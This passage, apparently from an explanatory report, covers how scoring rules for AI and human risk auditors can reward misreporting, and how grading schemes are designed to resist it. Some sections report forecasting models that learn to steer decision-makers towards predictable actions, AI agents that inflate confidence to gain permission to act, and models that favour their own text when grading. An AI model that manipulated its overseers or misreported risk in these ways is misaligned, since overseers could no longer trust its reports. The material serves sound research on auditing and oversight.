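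The opposite worry is that an opinion causes a company to fail when it would otherwise have recovered, for example because its bank reads the opinion and refuses to renew a loan. This is difficult to establish because auditors give the opinion to the companies they consider weakest, based partly on what managers tell them in private. Flagged companies would therefore fail more often than others with similar accounts even if nobody read the opinions. Gleason, Nagle and colleagues, in *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, found that the self-fulfilling effect was stronger around the corporate scandals that led to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an American accounting law of 2002, but not during the global financial crisis. That is a little puzzling if nervous lenders are the main mechanism, since lenders were very nervous then too.

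Auditors who fear this effect may withhold warnings. In the experiment in *Going-concern judgments*, some participants played auditors and others played clients, who could switch auditors to avoid a bad opinion. When a bad opinion could cause the client to fail, auditors issued fewer bad opinions and clients switched more often, particularly when the audit evidence was a poor guide to survival. Missing opinions are a worse problem for a grader than distorted outcomes, because the record doesn't show flags that nobody wrote down.

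### When no single number is right

Forecasts that influence what they predict are called *performative*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) represents this influence with a function $f$, so that if the auditor states a probability $q$, the probability of harm becomes $f(q)$. Her statement is honest if she still believes it after making it, which means that $f(q)=q$. Such a $q$ is a fixed point of $f$.

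When a warning changes the outcome, there may be no accurate forecast for the auditor to give. Suppose a pharmacy chain brings in its pharmacists whenever the auditor puts the risk of an overdose above 10%, and that this lowers the risk from 20% to 2%. A forecast above 10% is too high, because the chain acts on it and the risk falls to 2%. A forecast of 10% or less is too low, because the chain does nothing and the risk stays at 20%. The auditor gets the best expected Brier score, about 0.026, by reporting just above 10%, the lowest figure that gets the chain to act, even though the risk will then be 2%.

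When the influence is gradual, an honest number usually exists but the score still pulls the auditor away from it. Her expected Brier score is $f(q)(1-q)^2+(1-f(q))q^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition for the best report between 0 and 100%:

$$q-f(q)=f'(q)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

The left side is the amount by which she misstates the risk. It is zero only if her report has no influence at the margin or if she says exactly 50%. Here are two cases with the same honest answer:

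| | A higher figure makes the company more careful | A higher figure attracts attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after she states $q$ | $0.3-0.5q$ | $0.15+0.25q$ |
| Honest report | 20% | 20% |
| Report with the best expected score | 27.5% | 5% |
| Actual risk after that report | 16.25% | 16.25% |

She overstates the risk in the first case and understates it in the second. Each lie lowers her expected score from 0.16 to about 0.149 because it makes the harm rarer and therefore easier to predict.

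That side effect is welcome here, but above 50% the same incentive can make the harm more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, which depositors read before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. But predicting a run with certainty gives the best expected Brier score, and it raises the probability of a run to about 95%.

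A better scoring rule can only partly fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which only one report is honest and a different report has a higher expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the report influences the outcome, the best-scoring report is almost never honest. For yes-or-no events, they construct rules that keep the misstatement as small as the grader likes, provided that the influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy very unevenly. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. No rule can keep the misstatement arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

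They have more success with AI forecasters that learn without accounting for their own influence. Developers could repeatedly update a model to match the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts. In the first column of the table, an opening forecast of 30% leads to a risk of 15%, a forecast of 15% leads to 22.5%, and the sequence settles at the honest 20%. With the pharmacy's threshold, the model would alternate between 20% and 2% indefinitely.

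### Two forecasts instead of one

The pharmacy auditor can avoid this problem by forecasting each decision separately. She might write "20% if the chain launches the assistant unchanged on 1 March, and 2% if it launches that day with pharmacists answering every question about children's doses". Her report can affect which launch takes place, but it no longer affects whether either number is right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) compares such pairs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's forecasts, which give a temperature for each of several pollution scenarios.

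This works in general only if the warning influences the outcome solely through the decision the forecast names. A going-concern opinion breaks this rule because lenders react to the opinion itself, whatever the company decides. The leaking chatbot has the same problem if attackers can read the flag. The auditor could deal with that by adding "and the flag stays confidential until the repair" to the condition.

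If the chain brings in the pharmacists, a quiet year counts towards her 2% and leaves her 20% untested.

### Why the gap between two conditional forecasts is not the effect of the fix

A company will naturally read "20% if unchanged, 2% if fixed" to mean that the fix removes 18 points of risk, which is correct only if the auditor was estimating the effect of the fix. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without a government mask mandate. She might reason that a mandate was most likely if the epidemic got bad, and so predict more deaths with the mandate, even if she was sure that masks saved lives.

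Similarly, more dangerous systems are more likely to be fixed. Suppose an auditor raises 100 flags that look alike to her. Half concern systems that are in fact quite dangerous, and the company's engineers can usually tell which. Each fix cuts the system's risk by two thirds.

| Systems | Flags | Fixed | Risk if fixed | Launched unchanged | Risk if unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous | 50 | 45 | 12% | 5 | 36% |
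| Less dangerous | 50 | 5 | 1% | 45 | 3% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 10.9% | 50 | 6.3% |

The risk of harm would be 19.5% if no systems were fixed and 6.5% if all 100 were. But if the grader asks for the probability of harm "if the company fixes the system" and "if it doesn't", the correct answers are 10.9% and 6.3%, which an executive could misread as evidence that fixes cause harm.

Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government implemented the policy immediately, with everything else the same, so that the forecaster doesn't have to consider what led to the decision. The word "immediately" matters because the epidemic would be different a year later, and she would have to forecast that as well. For a flag, the wording might be "if the company launches today's version on Monday, whatever its engineers find out in the meantime", and the right answer to that question is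 19.5%.

Better wording still doesn't solve the selective labels problem. If the auditor answers 19.5% and the grader compares this with the 6.3% harm rate among the 50 systems that the company launched unchanged, the auditor will appear to have overstated the risk threefold. For a fair test, something other than the engineers' judgment has to decide which systems stay unchanged.

### Forecasts that choose the action

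Scoring is also harder when the company acts on the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to a choice between two repairs. A fault has a 50% chance of returning within a month after the first repair and a 75% chance after the second. The company will choose whichever repair the auditor rates as less likely to fail, and will score only her forecast for that repair.

If she is honest, the company chooses the first repair and she expects a Brier score of 0.25. If she claims 80% for the first and gives an honest 75% for the second, the company chooses the second and she expects 0.1875. She has steered the company to the worse repair because its result is easier to predict, and nobody will test the 80% because the company didn't choose the first repair.

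The example comes from Othman and Sandholm, who proved a general impossibility result in 2010. Hudson (2024) summarises it in *Joint Scoring Rules*. If a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best according to one expert, no symmetric scoring rule can be relied on to make that expert report the best action truthfully. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it does not depend on which ones the decision-maker prefers.

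When a harm is rare, the auditor is usually tempted to exaggerate the risk rather than steer the company towards danger, because below 50% the safer option is also the more predictable one. Suppose pharmacists are so expensive that the chain will hire them only if the risk is above 25%. If she honestly says 20%, the chain launches unchanged and her expected score is 0.16. If she says 30%, the chain pays for the pharmacists, and her honest forecast of 2% for that launch has a better expected score of 0.02. An auditor whose record consists of accurate "if fixed" forecasts may have built it by overstating every "if unchanged" forecast.

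Scoring an auditor against a crowd gives her another motive to misreport. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers a market thinks more likely to finish on time. The market puts the first developer's chance at 60% and the second's at 80%. An expert who believes the chances are 70% and 80% can earn something only by correcting the first estimate, and she is paid for that only if the manager hires the first developer. She therefore profits by driving down the estimate for the second developer, even though she believes he is the better choice. An auditor with inside knowledge of one of two possible repairs would have the same reason to disparage the other.

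### Leaving some flags unfixed at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that strictly rewarding truthful forecasts for every action requires the decision-maker to give every action some chance of happening. Suppose a company is certain to fix a system, and two auditors disagree only about the risk of launching it unchanged. Any given report earns both auditors the same expected score, because the system is never launched unchanged. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

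If every action does have a chance, the grader takes an ordinary proper score and divides it by the probability of the action that the company took:

$$\frac{S(q_a,y)}{r_a},$$

where $q_a$ is the forecast for action $a$, $y$ is the outcome and $r_a$ is the probability with which the company chose $a$. This is inverse probability weighting again, except that the company sets the probabilities itself and so knows them exactly. An action with probability $r_a$ contributes $r_a\times S/r_a=S$ to the expected total, so the auditor gains nothing by making it more or less likely. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those that rarely come up.

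Suppose a company has 1,000 minor flags, each with a 20% risk if left alone, and a random draw picks 5% of them to stay unfixed. Each "if unchanged" forecast that the grader scores then counts 20 times:

| What happens to a flag | Chance | Brier score | Score after dividing by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fixes it | 95% | none | 0 |
| It stays unfixed and no harm follows | 4% | 0.04 | 0.8 |
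| It stays unfixed and harm follows | 1% | 0.64 | 12.8 |
| Average | | 0.16 if every flag stayed unfixed | 0.16 |

The average is right, but a single harm adds 12.8 points to the auditor's penalty, while 95% of her forecasts add nothing. Using so few outcomes also makes the estimated rate of harm less precise. If the draw picks exactly 50 flags and ten lead to harm, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of about 11 percentage points. With all 1,000 outcomes, the margin would be about 2.5 percentage points. Telling a true rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 108 resolved flags, so the company would need about 2,160 eligible ones.

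A smaller chance makes the problem worse, because each outcome counts 100 times at 1% and 1,000 times at 0.1%. Chen and colleagues show in their paper on decision markets that the most a decision-maker might have to pay the experts grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero.

The method is indefensible for grave harms. If each of the 1,000 flags concerned a 20% risk that a child would overdose, leaving 50 unfixed to score the auditor more accurately would be expected to injure about ten children. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. An auditor that knows the company would never go through with the draw has no reason to report the risk honestly.

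A company can reasonably leave minor flagged problems, such as a few clumsy answers about opening hours, unfixed for a month. If its engineers have a backlog, it may not even have to give up any fixes. The engineers can make the repairs in random order and track what happens with the flags still waiting. They have to keep to that order, because if a manager moves the more worrying flags to the front, the ones left waiting will again be those that seemed less serious.

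A sandbox (a closed copy of the system with simulated users) is better still for anything dangerous. The company can run both the unchanged and the fixed version there for every flag, and needs a draw only if the runs are expensive. The auditor should forecast the sandbox results separately, since simulated parents may not behave like real ones.

### Scores that remove the reason to steer

Companies that won't randomise can at least stop rewarding auditors for easy cases. A Brier score contains an unavoidable part, $p(1-p)$, which depends on how predictable the outcome is. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating that part and taking it out. If $n$ comparable cases followed the same decision, the auditor stated $q$ for all of them and a share $\hat p$ came true, her penalty is

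$$(\hat p-q)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The second term corrects for chance variation in $\hat p$. On average, an honest auditor scores zero whether the company launches unchanged at 20% or with pharmacists at 2%, so she gains nothing by frightening the company into adding pharmacists. But she also gains nothing by being truthful about the launch that doesn't happen. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each decision. If the grader groups flags only by the stated probability, the method measures miscalibration but not discrimination.

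Another option is to ask the auditor for a recommendation and reward her according to how well things turn out for the company. Chen and colleagues show that this can elicit the best action without randomness, but it reveals little about her calibration. If she recommends the pharmacists, the grader learns only that she thinks they are worth the cost. She could believe that whether she puts the risk without them at 20% or 90%.

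*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists using outcomes that are fixed before the decision as another way around the impossibility. For AI flags, this is often the easiest way. The grader can ask the pharmacy's assistant the 500 questions again before anyone repairs it, so the auditor's forecast of the number of bad answers can't change the result. As before, this tests her only on the flaw, not the harm.

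### Setting two auditors against each other

Hudson avoids the impossibility by using more than one forecaster. Each auditor gives a probability for every option, the company picks one, and each auditor's score for that option is compared with the average score of the others, so one auditor can gain only if another loses. If the company chooses an option with an easily predicted outcome, every auditor's raw score improves equally and their relative scores stay the same.

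In the earlier example of two repairs with risks of 50% and 75%, suppose both auditors tell the lie that worked before, claiming 80% for the first repair and 75% for the second. The company chooses the second and the auditors tie. If one of them switches to an honest 50% for the first repair and the company believes her, it chooses the first repair instead. Her expected Brier score is then 0.25 and her rival's is $0.25+(0.8-0.5)^2=0.34$, so she wins by 0.09. The shared lie doesn't last because either auditor can win by exposing it.

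The company also needs a suitable rule for combining the forecasts. Hudson's main theorem uses an "optimistic" rule, under which the company judges each option by its most favourable forecast. One honest auditor is then enough to stop the others from making a good option look bad. If an auditor makes a bad option look good, the others can report its true risk and outscore her when the company chooses it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no auditor can gain by changing only her own report, the company takes the best action and all the auditors are honest about it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

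The optimistic rule seems a poor choice for safety decisions because it assumes that all the auditors know the true probabilities. If the true risk is 20% and two honest auditors estimate it at 12% and 28%, the company will act on 12%, and over many flags it will systematically favour underestimates. Hudson proves a similar result for a company that averages two auditors' forecasts, provided that its preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Averaging would give 20% in this example. With three or more auditors, averaging works only if they can coordinate or if the company occasionally leaves one of them out at random.

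Real auditors don't share all their information, and no theorem yet covers that case, but Hudson tested it in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models learned to forecast while their forecasts influenced a simulated decision-maker. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, because they had learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising, even when random changes to the network gave the competing forecasts different information. In a second experiment, competition between two different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than training it in a setting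 that no longer rewarded manipulation.

That is encouraging for AI auditors, since a company can run two copies of a model for far less money than it would spend on a second audit team. But a zero-sum score measures only which auditor did better than the other. If two copies both gave a 2% probability to risks that were actually 20% likely, both would score zero every time, and only a comparison with real outcomes would reveal the error.

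## When the auditor gains from the decision or influences the grading

Like the other scores so far, a zero-sum score rewards honesty only if the auditor cares about nothing but the score. Most auditors also care what the client does with the flag. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true figures were typically higher. Audits were 80% more likely to understate pollution when the plant picked and paid the auditor. When plants had to use auditors whom they neither chose nor paid directly, the reports became more truthful and the plants cut their pollution.

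### A score plus a stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) models the payoff of an expert with a stake in the decision as her accuracy score plus whatever she gains from the decision her forecast brings about. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. She will exaggerate the chance of rain whenever she gains more from the booking than she loses in accuracy score.

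An auditor's stake can bias her risk estimates upward or downward. If she wants to look influential, or also sells repairs, she gains when the company acts on her flag. If she hopes for next year's contract, she may gain when the company can launch on time. Fear of blame usually leads her to raise her estimates, because nobody can accuse her of missing a risk that the company fixed.

Suppose the company uses the Brier score, and being heeded is worth as much to the auditor as an improvement of 0.04 in her score. If she believes that the risk is $p$ and reports $r$, then the part of her expected payoff that she can influence is

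$$0.04\,h(r)-(r-p)^2,$$

where $h(r)$ is the chance that the company heeds a report of $r$.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a fix is worth making whenever the risk is above 10%. If the company acts on every report of 10% or more, the auditor will never report less than 10%. Even if she thinks a risk is zero, she loses only $0.10^2=0.01$ by reporting 10% and gains 0.04.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that this problem comes from the decision-maker's own best rule. The paper studies an AI agent that reports its chance of success and gains from permission to act, but the argument also applies to an auditor who gains when the company acts on its warnings. The distortion would be harmless if the chance of acting rose in a straight line with the report. With $h(r)=r$, for example, every report below 98% would be two points too high, and the company could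 subtract two points. But under this rule the company would fix a 5% risk 7% of the time and leave a 60% risk alone 38% of the time. It would rather fix everything above 10% and nothing below. Any rule that achieves this must change abruptly somewhere, which gives an auditor near that point a reason to exaggerate.

Since the company can predict the exaggeration, it can move its threshold to absorb it. An auditor who believes $p$ will stretch her report up to a threshold $t$ if $(t-p)^2<0.04$, which means that $t$ is less than 20 points above her belief. The company should therefore act only on reports of at least

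$$t=0.10+\sqrt{0.04}=0.30.$$

| Auditor's belief | Her report | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Her belief | Leaves the system alone |
| 10% to 30% | 30% | Fixes it |
| Above 30% | Her belief | Fixes it |

These are the decisions the company would have made with honest reports and a threshold of 10%. Blame can work the same way. If an auditor loses 0.4 when harm follows an unheeded flag, being heeded is worth 0.04 to her when she believes the probability of harm is 10%, and 30% is again the right threshold. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a threshold works for every strictly proper score, provided that the stake isn't too large, although the square-root formula is specific to the Brier score. The threshold doesn't depend on how many of the flagged systems are dangerous. It also doesn't have to be a sharp cutoff. Here the company could ignore reports up to 20%, heed all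 those from 30%, and let the chance of acting rise steadily in between. A more gradual increase would cause some wrong decisions.

But the numbers are misleading for anyone grading the auditor. She may report 30% when she believes anything from 10% to 30%. If those beliefs are spread evenly, about 20% of the flags at 30% will come true, and a grader who doesn't know about her stake will call her overconfident. No correction can recover the separate beliefs, because they all produced the same report. Lovén and Tarkoma accept inflated reports where only the decision matters, but not where somebody else relies on the number, as when a clinician reads a triage score. A calibration record is a case of the second kind.

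The cluster of reports at exactly 30% is some evidence of misreporting, since honest beliefs would rarely cluster at the figure that triggers a fix. The Gujarat auditors' readings similarly clustered just below the pollution standard.

The method also requires the company to know the stake. If it sets the threshold at 30% because it assumes a stake of 0.04, this is what happens when the assumption is wrong:

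| Actual stake | Risks that the company fixes |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Those above 20% |
| 0.04 | Those above 10% |
| 0.09 | Practically all of them |

An auditor who gains when the company leaves the system alone is harder to deal with. The company would have to lower the threshold by 20 points from 10%, which is impossible. With the Brier score and a break-even point of 10%, it can correct for such a stake only up to 0.01, because an auditor who believes 10% and reports zero loses only $0.10^2$. This limitation is serious because a wish to please the client is probably common and the break-even point for a grave harm may be far below 10%. The log score works better because it penalizes reports near zero very heavily. A stake of 0.04, in units of that score, would move the threshold from 10% to about 3.6%.

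Lovén and Tarkoma's model has a single decision and a yes-or-no outcome, and the report doesn't change the risk itself. (If it does, the least distorting score depends on how the report moves the risk, as *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) found.)

### Escaping the grade by being heeded

The most important assumption, which Boutilier also makes, is that the expert gets a score whatever the decision-maker does. A rain forecast can be scored wherever the mayor holds the ceremony. But once a company fixes a system, a flag about launching it unchanged has no outcome to score. If the company scores only the flags it overrides, an auditor loses nothing by exaggerating a risk up to 30%, because nobody will score that report.

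If a flag the company acts on adds nothing to the auditor's total penalty, she would exaggerate even without a stake in the decision. Suppose she believes the risk is 5%. If she reports 5%, her expected penalty is 0.0475. If she reports 30%, the company fixes the system and her penalty is zero.

The ledger of 1,000 flags contains a milder version of this incentive. The company knew the outcomes of 80 of the 300 flags at 20%, but of only ten of the 100 at 60%. An auditor who honestly puts a risk at 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if the company scores the flag, or about 0.043 after allowing for the chance that it won't. If she reports 60% instead, the expected penalty on a scored flag doubles to 0.32, but the flag has only a 10% chance of being scored, so her overall expected penalty falls to 0.032.

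As Sempere and Lawsen showed, a forecaster who chooses her own questions can protect her average score by skipping the uncertain ones. If her average is already as good as 0.01, any forecast between 10% and 90% will make it worse, whatever happens. An auditor can protect her average without skipping questions, because if she exaggerates a risk, the company will take the flag off her record.

Giving every heeded flag a fixed penalty still rewards misreporting, but the auditor now gains by understating risk instead of overstating it. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 and the threshold for acting on a flag is 30%. An auditor who believes the risk is 35% gets a penalty of 0.25 if she says so, but expects only about 0.23 if she says 29%. She therefore understates the risk, and the company leaves it alone.

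The problem also doesn't arise when the outcome is fixed before the decision, as with the pharmacy assistant's answers to the 500 questions. The shifted threshold therefore works much better for flags about flaws than for flags about harm, unless some of the heeded flags are randomly chosen to be left unfixed.

### Who writes the answer key

An auditor may also be able to influence the recorded outcome. Suppose she puts 60% on a "serious incident" at each of ten systems, and the company launches all ten unchanged. After a year, two of them have injured someone and another four have had near misses. The company then asks her to define "serious incident". If she includes near misses, six of her ten flags came true and she is perfectly calibrated, but if she excludes them, only two came true. She may sincerely remember that she always meant to include near misses.

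In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna proposes that a report may inform the decision but must not affect the label, which is the recorded outcome later used to grade the report. The *leakage*, $\varepsilon$, is the largest difference in the probability of any label between the actual labelling procedure and a reference procedure that doesn't use the auditor's report. If changing the label can alter the auditor's score by at most $L$, which is 1 for the Brier score, then leakage can reduce the advantage of honesty by at most $2L\varepsilon$. The factor of two arises because leakage can both lower the expected score of an honest report and raise that of a dishonest one.

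Let $M$ be the least that a lie costs her under the reference procedure, and $D$ the most that she can gain through the company's decision. Honesty is her best policy if

$$M>D+2L\varepsilon.$$

Suppose she may state only 5%, 20% or 60%, and one of these is what she believes. The cheapest lie is to swap 5% and 20%, which costs her $0.15^2=0.0225$. If she has no stake in the decision, the leakage must be below about 1.1%. (If she could state any probability, tiny lies would cost almost nothing and the condition could never hold, which is another reason to allow only a few.)

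Higher pay for accuracy can outweigh the auditor's stake in the decision, but it can't offset her influence over the grading. With a leakage of 0.5%, the advantage of honesty is at least $0.0225-0.01=0.0125$, so the company can outweigh a stake of 0.04 by multiplying the auditor's accuracy pay by more than 3.2. With a leakage of 2%, the guaranteed advantage is negative, and in the worst case more pay makes manipulation more profitable.

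The company can instead send a random share of flags to the reference procedure. If leakage is 2% and the auditor has no stake in the decision, that share would have to be about 44%. The selection must not depend on anything in the report, or the auditor will lie wherever checks are rare.

According to *Beyond Self-Resolution*, having a second model resolve an AI auditor's flags doesn't make the resolution independent if that model reads the auditor's report, a summary derived from it or criteria that the report could alter. The paper also cites evidence that language models favour text they recognise as their own, so using two copies of one model is a poor choice. A company can check for leakage by giving the resolver the same incident files with and without the auditor's report. This test can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, so it is safer to keep the report out of the files altogether.

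Fixing the criteria before launch stops the auditor from adjusting them later, but she can still choose convenient ones. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a company that must decide whether to replace its old software:

| | Minor failure | Major failure | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| New software | 5% | 20% | 25% |

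The company deploys the new software if the expert forecasts only "any failure", but keeps the old software if she forecasts minor and major failures separately, even though all her numbers are accurate either way. Hudson and colleagues prove that, in general, no scoring rule can ensure that a lone expert picks the simplest categories that still lead to the right decision. When the company sees only the combined category, it can't tell whether the distinction she left out would have mattered.

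Their remedy is to let a second expert split the categories further. If the split changes the decision, the second expert gains and the first loses. For the ten systems above, a second auditor could propose, before launch, dividing "serious incident" into injuries and near misses. This should work as long as the two auditors don't collude.

### Passing a calibration test while withholding information

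Even if every flag gets an outcome and the grading is fair, an auditor can pass a calibration test and still mislead the company. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) describes a place where the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who knows this could make her forecasts less informative by saying 60% after two thirds of the wet days and one third of the dry ones, and 40% after the rest. It will rain on 60% of the days when she says 60% and on 40% of the days when she says 40%, so she passes.

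Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a forecaster who has to pass a calibration test can blend her honest forecasts in any way that keeps them calibrated, but can't make them more extreme. They assume that the statistics of the process don't drift and that the penalty for failing the test is large enough. They apply the result to a financial platform whose users stay longer when forecasts are vague. The platform's honest forecasts would be 5% and 95%, but it may earn more by announcing 15% and 85% while remaining perfectly calibrated.

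An auditor who wants to spare her client expensive repairs could do the same. Suppose she flags 300 systems and knows that 100 carry a 20% risk of harm and 200 carry a 2% risk. The client fixes any system she rates above 10%. If she reports the risks honestly, the client fixes the 100 riskier systems, preventing 20 of the 24 expected harms. If she reports 8% for all 300, the client fixes nothing and about 24 harms follow. Her calibration looks perfect because 24 is 8% of 300.

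The Brier score penalises her for this. Her expected average is 0.0736 instead of the 0.0664 she would get if she were honest and the company scored all 300 forecasts. But the contract may easily be worth more to her than a difference of 0.0072 per flag. Her discrimination is zero, but so is that of an honest auditor who couldn't tell the dangerous systems from the safe ones. A grader can distinguish the two auditors only by looking at the evidence each had.

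Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about what generates the outcomes can still produce calibrated forecasts, and Jain and Perchet build on that proof. Such methods adjust forecasts to past outcomes, and AI auditors probably learn the outcomes too slowly to use them. Still, a company that hires auditors on calibration alone could hire one who is hiding something or one who knows nothing.

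### Weakening the stake

With the Brier score, the exaggeration near a threshold grows with the square root of the stake. Cutting the stake from 0.04 to 0.01 therefore only halves the exaggeration, and some reports are still 10 percentage points too high.

Boutilier's solution is to cancel the auditor's stake in being heeded. The company pays her for accuracy and deducts 0.04 every time it heeds one of her flags. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal must include such a deduction. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that the deduction leads to no better decisions than a shifted threshold does, but it does produce honest probabilities, which a grader needs. The contract would be awkward to explain, since the auditor loses money whenever the client takes her advice. The company also has to know the stake. Even if it knows each of her possible gains to within 0.01, Boutilier's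 bound implies that she can still profit from misstating a risk by up to 14 points. Hiding the threshold from her reduces her incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

Making the auditor's pay independent of the decision is simpler, and the Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this kind of reform can work. The plants there lost control over both the choice of auditor and the payment, so the overall result doesn't show which mattered more. An auditor paid a flat fee would still have much of her stake in the decision if the developer paying her also decides whom to hire next year. For AI auditors, the stake may come from training that rewards a model for having its advice accepted as well as for accuracy. The developer can reduce the weight on acceptance if it knows that weight.

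An independent resolver reduces leakage but does not change the auditor's stake in the decision. The resolver also depends on the company for logs and access, and has a reason to find that no harm occurred if the company pays for its work.

The company can also delay the scores until the engagement is over. It then can't use a renewal to bargain over the verdict, and the auditor has less opportunity to influence the resolver. But a distant score matters less to her. If she values a score two years from now at half its value today, her stake of 0.04 counts as 0.08 relative to the score, and she will exaggerate by up to 28 points instead of 20. The company could offset this by holding back part of her fee until the scores arrive, as long as the amount it then pays depends only on her accuracy.

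## Scoring auditors against one another when no outcome will come

Holding back part of an auditor's fee is pointless if her forecast will never be scored, as happens when the company fixes the risk. Catastrophes pose a similar problem because they can prevent the reward from being paid. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of an expert who estimates the chance that her client will go bankrupt. She can collect her reward only if the client survives, so she does best by reporting a chance of zero.

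The grader can instead compute a peer score from other auditors' reports. (Metaculus's Peer scores are different because they also use the outcome.) A peer score is available as soon as everyone has reported, but it rewards an auditor for agreeing with her colleagues, which is useful only if agreement is a sign of being right.

### Reciprocal scoring step by step

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle. Applied to a flag, it works like this:

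1. The grader recruits auditors with good records on flags that did resolve, and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. The members of each group share evidence, and then each states a probability.
3. The grader finds the median probability in each group.
4. Each auditor's penalty is the squared distance between her probability and the *other* group's median.

Suppose the five auditors in one group put the risk of an overdose at 10%, 15%, 20%, 22% and 30%, so their median is 20%. An auditor in the other group who said 25% gets a penalty of $0.05^2=0.0025$, and one who said 40% gets 0.04.

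This calculation doesn't use any facts about overdoses, so if both groups said 3% without reading anything, they would all get perfect scores. Karger and colleagues respond to this problem with an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these is an equilibrium if all three choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead them to the same number as hers, they can win only by doing it too.

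The assumption that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer is reasonable for counting bad answers among 500, but competent people who have studied catastrophic risks from AI for years still disagree widely.

Karger and colleagues also describe a model in which each forecaster gets a noisy but unbiased estimate of the truth. A forecaster then expects the others' average to equal her own estimate, so she can report it honestly and still expect to agree with them. If all the estimates share a bias that nobody knows about, she reasons the same way, and the forecasters agree on a wrong answer.

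### Ways to game it, and the replies

When forecasters are scored against one another, one who thinks her colleagues are too optimistic can expect a better score by reporting their number instead of her own. Karger and colleagues reply that she has little reason to think so if the tournament admits only people with strong records. To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the group's discussion and having outside judges grade the written reasoning. Two friends in different groups could also agree on their numbers in advance. The organisers can make this harder by keeping the groups anonymous or by using more than two groups.

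Private information is a harder problem for auditors. Suppose an auditor finds an alarming log file that raises her estimate from 20% to 60%. If the other group hasn't seen the file, its median will be about 20%, so reporting 60% will worsen her score. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the file, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

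Audit teams are much smaller than that. With a squared penalty, her best report is the median she expects from the other group. If that median will be 60% when anyone there finds the file and 20% otherwise, her best report depends on the size of the group:

| People in the other group | Chance that someone finds the file | Her best report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 60% |

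When the other group has three people, the scheme rewards her for hiding most of what she learned. The grader could let her share the file with that group before anyone reports, as long as she doesn't share her probability.

### What the experiments found

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people from an online survey platform to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for a date less than four weeks away. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group competed for bonuses based on accuracy, under what the study calls Brier scoring. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in the ACE tournament. In the control group, a lottery decided who got the bonuses.

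The study measured errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better:

| Condition | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average. On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring, and both clearly beat no scoring. On the full-distribution measure in the last column, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). But that measure is flawed because it adds up the squared distances from the outcome to each of the five percentiles a forecaster stated, so giving the same number for all five produces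 the best expected result. The gap therefore doesn't show that reciprocal scoring produced worse ranges.

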